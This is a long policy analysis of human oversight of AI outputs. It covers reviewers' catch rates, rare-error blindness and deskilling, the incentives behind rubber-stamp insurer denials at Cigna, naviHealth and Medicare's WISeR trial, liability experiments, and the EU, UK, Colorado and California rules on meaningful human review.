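Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. In the invented prescription service, reviewers must catch 40% of errors to justify escalating the doubtful cases, so the service would lose by escalating them if its reviewers did no better than these doctors.

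The study is weaker evidence about the effect of message volume, because the doctors had only 18 messages and the researchers didn't compare short sessions with long ones. It does show that doctors can miss most errors well before the end of a long shift. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes without them, such as giving outdated vaccination advice.

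Careful checking can use up the time that drafts are supposed to save. C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* describes a Dartmouth study that analysed 146,000 patient-message conversations and tested drafts from six AI models. The study found that correcting a draft can take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. Both findings could be true, because drafts vary in quality and a doctor who sends a draft unread saves the most time. A hospital therefore can't treat faster responses as proof that the drafts are good.

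In offices, too, AI can produce work much faster than people can check it. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion with people from industry to describe a 50-page report that takes less than half an hour to generate and hours to review, and reviewers who sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. This evidence is anecdotal. A reviewer's fortieth case plausibly gets less attention than her fourth, but none of these studies measures how the share of errors reviewers catch changes over a day of reviewing.

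### Errors too rare to look for

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked near the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed.

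Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one set, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the set, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

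People are also more likely to miss a target if its kind is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their success rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A reviewer who checks 40 cases a day from a system that is right 99% of the time will see an error about once every two and a half days. If the errors come in ten equally common kinds, she will see each kind about once every five working weeks. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports concern among bank leaders that bored employees will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

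A more accurate system is still safer. If the miss rates from the mammography study applied here, reviewers would miss 12 of the 100 errors that a system with a 10% error rate makes in 1,000 cases, and 3 of the 10 that a system with a 1% error rate makes. But reviewing all 1,000 cases would prevent only 7 errors with the more accurate system, compared with 88 with the other. At the example's prices, reviewing the more accurate system would cost 20,000 and save 7,000. Reviewing every output from a system this accurate is a poor use of experts, and the organization shouldn't count on that review as its main protection.

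Escalation reduces the problem by concentrating errors in the cases reviewers see. If the prescription service sent all 1,000 daily requests to reviewers, about 4% of the outputs would be wrong. Among the 300 it escalates, about 12% are wrong, so each of eight reviewers sees four or five wrong outputs a day. But in the random sample of confident outputs, which the service needs for checking calibration, only one in 200 is wrong. It would be better for reviewers to decide the sampled cases without seeing the system's output, so that they don't have to search for such rare errors.

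Most of this evidence comes from searching images, which is a different task from reading a patient's record. But a reviewer reading a record must also decide when to stop, and she may stop sooner if she expects to find nothing. Even with images, the effect doesn't always appear. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, people didn't miss rare targets more often, possibly because the task was easy.

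Adding reviewers may not help either, because a majority vote will approve any error that most of them overlook. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the prevalence effect both in individual labellers and in the combined answers of groups. Groups usually made fewer mistakes than individuals. But in one test where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining more answers didn't reduce the miss rate.

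### Skill that fades with disuse

The best-known evidence of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used the software in some examinations but not in others. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after (summarized in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

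The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the fall. The patients before and after differed, and unrecorded differences may remain even though the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other recorded factors. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas doctors find. If the clinics became busier, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for cancer, hardly changed.

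The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so three months also seems a short time for them to lose their skill. A change of habit seems more likely. Zhou cites a study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was on, and they may have kept doing so when it was off.

A later trial in Norway didn't find a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

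| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using the software. The improvement didn't clearly last, so the software seems to have helped them without teaching them much. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps at the end than at the start and three found more. The trial can't exclude a moderate loss of skill in this group, because the margin of error allows a fall to roughly 23%.

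Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore be a temporary effect of working alongside the software. Even a temporary effect wouldn't reassure a designer much, since reviewers of escalated cases work alongside an AI system every day.

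Neither study tests the loss of routine work. The software assisted doctors who still examined every patient, whereas a system that answers 700 of 1,000 requests leaves the experts only the other 300. Their skills might then fade faster, or might last longer because they decide the remaining cases themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Polish result as a signal from a single study with a weak design, which seems right.

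### Leaving experts only the hard cases

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine diagnosis does harm even when the AI handles it well. AI performs reliably on common conditions and fails on rare ones, so clinicians would be left with only the most difficult patients. Toma and Yusupov expect complacency and a rapid loss of expertise to follow. They offer no new data, but the argument is plausible. Easy cases give doctors a rest between difficult ones, show them what normal looks like, and help junior staff learn. Tate and Yang ask where the next generation of expert reviewers will come from if organizations stop hiring juniors.

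Removing easy cases can leave reviewers more time for hard ones. Eight reviewers working eight-hour days have just under four minutes per request if they handle 1,000 a day, but nearly 13 minutes if they handle 300. The MASAI breast screening trial supports giving difficult cases extra attention, but its radiologists also kept their routine cases, so it doesn't test what happens when experts never see an easy one.

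The reply also holds only if the employer lets reviewers keep the saved time. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang of a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the prescription service dismissed half its reviewers, the rest would have 6.4 minutes for each hard case. They would have lost most of the extra time as well as the easy cases.

### Which remedies have people tried?

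**Minimum review times** are easy to enforce, because software can disable the approval button for the first few minutes, but laboratory results are discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Neither forcing people to answer more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Reviewers can also wait out a timer without reading the case. A minimum time may still be useful against haste, which those experiments weren't designed to study.

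Letting people take back a decision may work better. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. A prescription service could copy this by holding each approval for ten minutes before sending it to the pharmacy. This would help a reviewer who realizes soon afterwards that she clicked the wrong button, but not one who never opened the blood test results.

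Some kinds of screening have legal **caseload limits**. US federal rules allow a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. Such a limit prevents the worst overload, but a reviewer can meet it and still rush through every case, so it should come with protected time, as in Naito's untested proposal.

Rotation is standard in airport security. European rules normally limit a screener to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. Clinicians who review AI outputs could alternate between that work and seeing their own patients, which would give them a rest from reviewing and keep their clinical skills in use. Rotation doesn't make errors more common, so it should help more with fatigue than with the prevalence effect.

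**Mixing routine cases into the queue** would restore some practice and respite for reviewers. In the prescription example, sending a clear case to a reviewer costs 17 more than letting the system answer it, so adding 60 clear cases a day to the 300 escalated ones would cost an extra 1,020 a day. If each took the usual 12 minutes, the service would also need ten reviewers instead of eight to keep the queue stable. The share of wrong outputs in the queue would fall only slightly, from about 12% to 10%. Reviewers should decide the routine cases without seeing the system's output, because approving its answers is poor practice for making decisions.

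The only change that helped in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments was giving people short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A prescription service might apply this by starting each shift with ten old cases, half of them containing known errors. The extra false alarms would matter, because a reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs removes almost all the benefit of escalating a doubtful case.

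These remedies come mainly from laboratories and other industries. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Nobody seems to have compared the four remedies among people who review AI outputs for a living. An organization could test a remedy by using it in alternate weeks and having a second expert, with ample time, recheck the completed cases. In the prescription service, which escalates about 35 errors a day, one week with the remedy and one without would probably be enough to tell a catch rate of 75% from one of 60%.

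## What reviewers and their employers gain or lose by disagreeing

A reviewer with enough time, recent practice and a good screen may still approve an output she thinks is wrong, because disagreeing can leave her worse off than agreeing. Whether it does depends largely on how her employer pays her and judges her work, and on who takes the blame for a mistake.

### The reviewer's payoffs

Suppose a physician who reviews cases for the prescription service has a monthly target for completed cases. She can agree with the AI in one click. To disagree, she has to phone the patient, order a test and write a justification, which takes 15 extra minutes. This table uses invented figures for her losses, not the patient's.

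| Decision | AI's output | Time | Pay and standing | Blame | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | Short | Helps her meet the target | None | 0 |
| Agree | Wrong | Short | Helps her meet the target | Only if someone traces the error | 10 on average |
| Disagree | Right | Long | Hurts her figures, and she looks obstructive | For the delay | 14 |
| Disagree | Wrong | Long | Hurts her figures, with credit only if someone notices | None | 4 |

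The reviewer loses 4 by spending the extra 15 minutes, perhaps through a smaller bonus or an unpaid evening. If the AI was right, she also has to answer a complaint and loses another 10. She would lose 200 for approving a wrong output if someone traced the harm to her, but that happens only one time in 20, so her average loss is 10.

If p is the chance that the output is wrong, a reviewer personally loses 10p on average by agreeing and 4 + 10(1 − p) by disagreeing. These losses are equal when p is 0.7, so a reviewer who thinks the AI is probably wrong, with a 60% chance of error, still loses less by approving.

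The patient needs her to disagree at a much lower p. In the figures used earlier, an approved error causes a loss of 1,000, and 15 minutes of her time cost the service 25. If a needless override causes the patient a loss of 50 through delay, she should disagree whenever p is above about 7%. When p is between 7% and 70%, her own interest conflicts with the patient's.

These figures leave out conscience, which leads many reviewers to disagree even when they lose by it. But an employer that leaves reviewers worse off for disagreeing will get less disagreement, and may lose the reviewers most willing to disagree.

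### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Internal records from US health insurers, obtained by journalists and litigants, show some of what reviewers and their employers gain or lose by disagreeing with a system's output. The outputs in these records are mostly denials, meaning decisions not to pay for care. The system has reached a conclusion and a doctor signs it, so a denial isn't a refusal in the sense used so far.

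In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that is much simpler than modern AI. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each diagnosis, and software flags claims that don't match. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

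One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five working years. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a doctor who signed a wrong denial was unlikely to have it challenged.

Cigna had its own reason to avoid slower reviews. In 2014, before adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examine the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. Reviewing the claims this way would therefore have cost more than the denials saved.

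Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

Muney's argument has some merit. If a plan plainly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing to add. But some of the mismatches needed judgement. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one patient's vitamin D test, even though the test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer read the file and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

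### Targets at naviHealth

UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing home care for several insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained documents in which the company told case managers to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's estimate in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023. Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, and one said the company had fired her partly for missing it.

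A 1% margin leaves little room for judgement. One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted a 17-day stay for each, the total would be 459 days, and the case manager could add fewer than five days across the whole group. A nursing home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient who was predicted to leave after 13.2 days but needed intravenous medicine for another 16. Those extra days would be more than three times the case manager's allowance, unless other patients went home early.

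Case managers could only recommend more time, and physician reviewers made the decision. Former case managers said the physicians turned down most requests. When staff complained about one physician, a supervisor replied that the physician wasn't necessarily reading everything they sent. So the case managers, who knew the patients, had a reason not to ask for more time.

UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions by applying Medicare's coverage criteria, and that the target is one of several performance measures and doesn't apply to any individual patient's care. Even if that is true, the target could affect patients, because a case manager close to the limit may not ask for an extension. The reporting relies on internal documents and a handful of former employees, so it can't establish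 how many patients lost care they needed.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued both insurers in 2023, and by September 2026 neither case had reached trial. In March 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims against Cigna but let those of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed, because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). Cigna (2025) denies the remaining allegations and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In August 2026 the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other policyholders.

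The case against UnitedHealth took a similar course. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plan's documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could demand evidence of how those decisions were made. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over records on whether it designed nH Predict to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification in May. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit has no merit.

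People often quote a 90% error rate for nH Predict. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. The low appeal rate is better evidence about reviewers' incentives. Across all private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. About nine in ten denials therefore stood, whether or not they were correct, and caused the reviewer no trouble.

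### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance for older people, began using AI reviews in six states. Doctors there who want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 kinds of treatment, such as spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes for wounds, must now request it in advance. Private companies handle the requests under a six-year trial called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction.

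The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays these companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the software can approve a request alone, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. A company earns nothing from a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and it must process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense. CMS also audits the company's decisions and cuts its pay if too many are inaccurate.

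Low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5% to 10%, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). The article describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Suppose a company with 10,000 sound denials adds 1,200 bad ones that nobody appeals. Its savings rise by 12%, so even after a 10% cut it earns slightly more than before (1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008). CMS can also expel a company for frequent inaccuracy, which is a stronger deterrent if companies believe CMS will do it.

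The review requirement encourages approvals, because a denial takes up a clinician's time and an approval needn't. But signing a denial can take very little time, and the clinician works for a company that earns money only when Medicare doesn't pay. CMS could avoid this conflict by paying for reviews regardless of outcome, as it does with its regular claims contractors.

In the first three months, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected waste, so these totals don't show how many denials were wrong. A more useful figure would be how often the companies' clinicians overruled a denial the software had recommended.

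Delays are better documented. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, and told Virtix that its denial patterns raised questions. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that once took about two weeks to complete.

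Hanson notes that the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials argue that advance approval helps reduce fraud and contain costs, and that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous". KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* expected a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the affected treatments. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Federal funding has to be renewed by 11 December 2026, and opponents may try to use the funding bill to stop the trial.

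### Who takes the blame

Insurance reviewers who wrongly agree with the AI rarely hear about it, but in a hospital the patient may sue, and a record of the AI's opinion can become evidence. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

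| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse after disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right than after using no AI. When both the radiologist and the AI were wrong, their agreement gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference from using no AI was small enough to be due to chance. A radiologist who thinks an AI's warning is false therefore has a legal reason to order another scan anyway.

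The participants read short summaries and didn't deliberate as a jury would. The experiment also left out lawsuits by patients harmed when a radiologist follows a false alarm and orders a procedure, so it measures only one of the risks in the payoff table. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) covered treatment decisions. Mock jurors in that study were more lenient towards a doctor who had accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than towards one who had rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care got no similar benefit.

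Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people who supervise automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human supervisor can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. For example, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticized Uber for doing too little to prevent the inattention that monotonous supervision produces.

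Insurance claims adjusters face a milder version of this problem. In TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier*, adjusters describe correcting claims that AI has misclassified or summarized badly, and customers may assume the adjuster made the mistake. Employment of adjusters fell 21% in the year to May 2026. People who would struggle to find another job have more to lose by annoying their managers, so a weak job market probably makes reviewers more likely to agree with the AI.

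A reviewer is in a moral crumple zone if she is officially responsible for errors but lacks the time, information or authority to catch them. Blaming her then does little for safety, because she can't respond by reviewing better and can only quit or protect herself.

### When fear of blame causes needless overrides

Reviewers can also protect themselves by disagreeing too often. In the earlier example, suppose that every wrong approval is discovered and costs the physician 2,000. She would then do best to disagree whenever the chance of error is above 0.7%. She would therefore override all 300 outputs that the service escalates each day, although about 265 of them are correct.

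Field evidence from professional tennis suggests that fear of being overruled changes which mistakes people make. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that players can use to challenge a call. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. But they also called more balls in, which led to fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls. A wrong "out" call stops the point, and the correction is public and awkward. The paper estimates that umpires cared 37% more about avoiding wrong "out" calls under electronic review.

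The umpires decided first and the machine checked them, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who check machines. But it suggests that reviewers will make more of whichever mistake embarrasses them less. If managers investigate every harmful approval but never count needless overrides, they should expect more needless overrides, more second opinions and longer queues.

This doesn't happen everywhere. In the MASAI breast screening trial, radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women the software flagged as extra-high risk, but they worked in a country where patients rarely sue doctors.

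### Why an employer may prefer weak review

Human review can be worth paying for even if it catches no errors, because it helps a company defend itself. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and a doctor's signature at least makes the insurer appear to comply. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought the company's PxDx system might be in a legal grey zone, but the legal department approved it.

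As a rough illustration, suppose a very doubtful case in the prescription example has a 25% chance of an error that costs 1,000. The company normally pays a tenth of the losses from errors, but only a fiftieth if a physician has signed the decision, because the physician and her insurer then pay more. A two-minute review costs 3 and catches no errors, while a 12-minute review costs 20 and catches 60% of them. A refusal loses the company 30 in business, but total losses are 200 because the patient has nowhere else to go.

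| Response | Cost to the company | Cost to the company if it pays for all errors | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without review | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Two-minute review | 8 | 253 | 253 |
| 12-minute review | 22 | 120 | 120 |
| Refuse | 30 | 30 | 200 |

The two-minute review is the cheapest option for the company (first column) but the worst for everyone combined (last column). It prevents no errors, and the company saves money because the signature shifts the cost of those errors to somebody else. Refusal would at least avoid a wrong prescription, but it is the company's most expensive option.

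The protection an employer gets from a reviewer's signature may not last. The suits against Cigna and UnitedHealth both advanced because the insurers had told customers that clinicians would decide. An employer that promises human review but provides very little may have a good defence until a court orders it to produce the records. A signature alone will protect employers less as courts do this more often.

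### Changing the payoffs

An employer can change several entries in the reviewer's payoff table. Each row below makes one change to the original example, in which she disagrees only when the chance of error is above 70%, but the patient needs her to disagree whenever it is above 7%.

| Change | She disagrees when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| Extra time no longer reduces her pay | 50% |
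| No penalty for an honest override that proves wrong | 40% |
| Half of wrong approvals come to light, instead of one in 20 | 13% |

Finding more of the errors has the largest effect here because it multiplies a large loss, while the other changes remove small ones. Together, the first two changes would leave the reviewer nothing to lose by disagreeing, so she would override at the slightest doubt. Asking her for a brief reason would discourage careless overrides but not serious ones.

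The simplest change to reviewers' pay is to stop rewarding speed and agreement. An agreement target, like naviHealth's, is worse than a speed target because reviewers can meet a speed target by working efficiently but can meet an agreement target only by agreeing. The same problem can arise when regulators use agreement as a test of safety. The 95% agreement rule in some of Utah's newer pilots would pressure any physician employed by the company to agree, which is a good reason for the state to require independent physicians in the first stage.

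A fixed salary doesn't give reviewers enough reason to scrutinize an AI's output, because they can still save effort by agreeing with it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, including that people have a meaningful incentive to scrutinize the output. An employer could therefore pay a bonus for accuracy on cases with known answers, and count both missed errors and needless overrides against the reviewer, so that no one could earn it by automatically agreeing or disagreeing.

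Spatola also argues that reviewers must be able to use their override rights in practice. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a phone call, the software discourages disagreement. A service could let a reviewer stop an output with one click and pass the follow-up work to a colleague. Managers could ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, instead of only when a reviewer disagrees. The employer can also promise not to discipline a reviewer for a good-faith override that proves wrong, though it should still correct a pattern of poor judgement.

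Liability is harder to get right. If the deploying company had to pay for all errors, it would no longer have a reason to prefer a two-minute review. This would also fit the views of prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues, who held the AI company and the health system more responsible than the clinician. But the company would still lose little by refusing cases, so in the example it would refuse the case even though a proper review would be better for everyone. A regulator that makes deployers liable for errors should also count their refusals.

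Removing all liability from the reviewer also has a drawback, because if she faces no consequences for a wrong approval, only her conscience gives her a reason to disagree. A reasonable compromise is for the company to compensate the patient and for the reviewer to answer to her employer or professional body for careless work, judged in light of the time and information she had.

Courts can also reduce the penalty for disagreeing by telling jurors how often the AI is wrong. When Bernstein and colleagues gave participants the AI's rate of false alarms, the share who sided against the radiologist over the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the lung cancer case, the share fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hospitals that want radiologists to use their own judgement should therefore keep good records of the AI's false alarms.

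Apart from that experiment, there is little direct evidence for any of these remedies. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned professional reviewers of AI outputs to different pay schemes or liability rules and measured how many errors they caught. An insurer or hospital could run such a trial fairly cheaply by paying half its reviewers for completed cases and half for accuracy, and giving both groups the same cases.

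## Testing whether human review is substantive

An employer that rewards reviewers for agreeing with the machine can still truthfully say that a person checked every case. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to ask for more. Their rules list what a reviewer needs in order to disagree with a machine, and an audit can usefully start with that list. But none of the rules described here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organization has to measure for itself whether its reviewers find errors.

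### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions exist, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. European regulators say in their guidance that an organization cannot avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. In their view, the employee's involvement counts only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

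The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about a lender that had refused someone a loan after receiving information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a person sign off at the end therefore doesn't settle whether a decision was automated. The court didn't specify how often a lender must follow the score to count as drawing strongly on it.

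Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

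Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and to consider all the input data and other factors. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as fully automated.

The most detailed test is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers automated systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. From 1 January 2027, someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. They must consider the primary evidence, know the system's limits and the main factors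 behind its output, and not "default to the system output".

The state's attorney general adopted rules under this law on 19 November 2026. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, the state will presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or during the decision. In the rules' example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it. The evidence can show that the manager analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

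It can also include proof that the employer made a decision that contradicted the AI's output, which is a poor test because an employer can easily arrange a few disagreements. In the August draft, the presumption arose only if the outcome matched the output, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not include this condition. The August draft also offered two versions of the rebuttal test. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, expected employers to find one much easier to satisfy with their current practices.

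The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the presumption. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked Colorado to narrow the presumption to what the statute says, publish an estimate of compliance costs and allow at least 12 months to prepare. The request for a cost estimate is fair. But software can record most of the evidence automatically, and an employer without such records doesn't know whether its human review works. The rules have little force for now, because a court order blocks enforcement until two weeks after a judge decides a challenge by the AI company xAI.

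California takes a different approach. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's new privacy rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses a strong reason to claim that their reviewers meet all three conditions.

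A California law in force since 2025 bars insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other professional who is competent in the clinical issue must make the decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. Colorado's HB 26-1139, on AI in insurers' coverage decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

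| | Information | Competence | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | System's limits and how to read its output | Necessary competence and training | No minimum | Override or stop |
| UK guidance | All input data and other factors | Enough to go against the system | No minimum | Go against the system |
| Colorado law and rules | Primary evidence, system's limits, main factors | Training and subject expertise | "Reasonably necessary" | Approve, modify or override |
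| California privacy rules | Output and other relevant information | Can interpret the output | No minimum | Make or change the decision |
| California insurance law | Patient's history and circumstances, doctor's recommendation | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | No minimum | Makes the decision |

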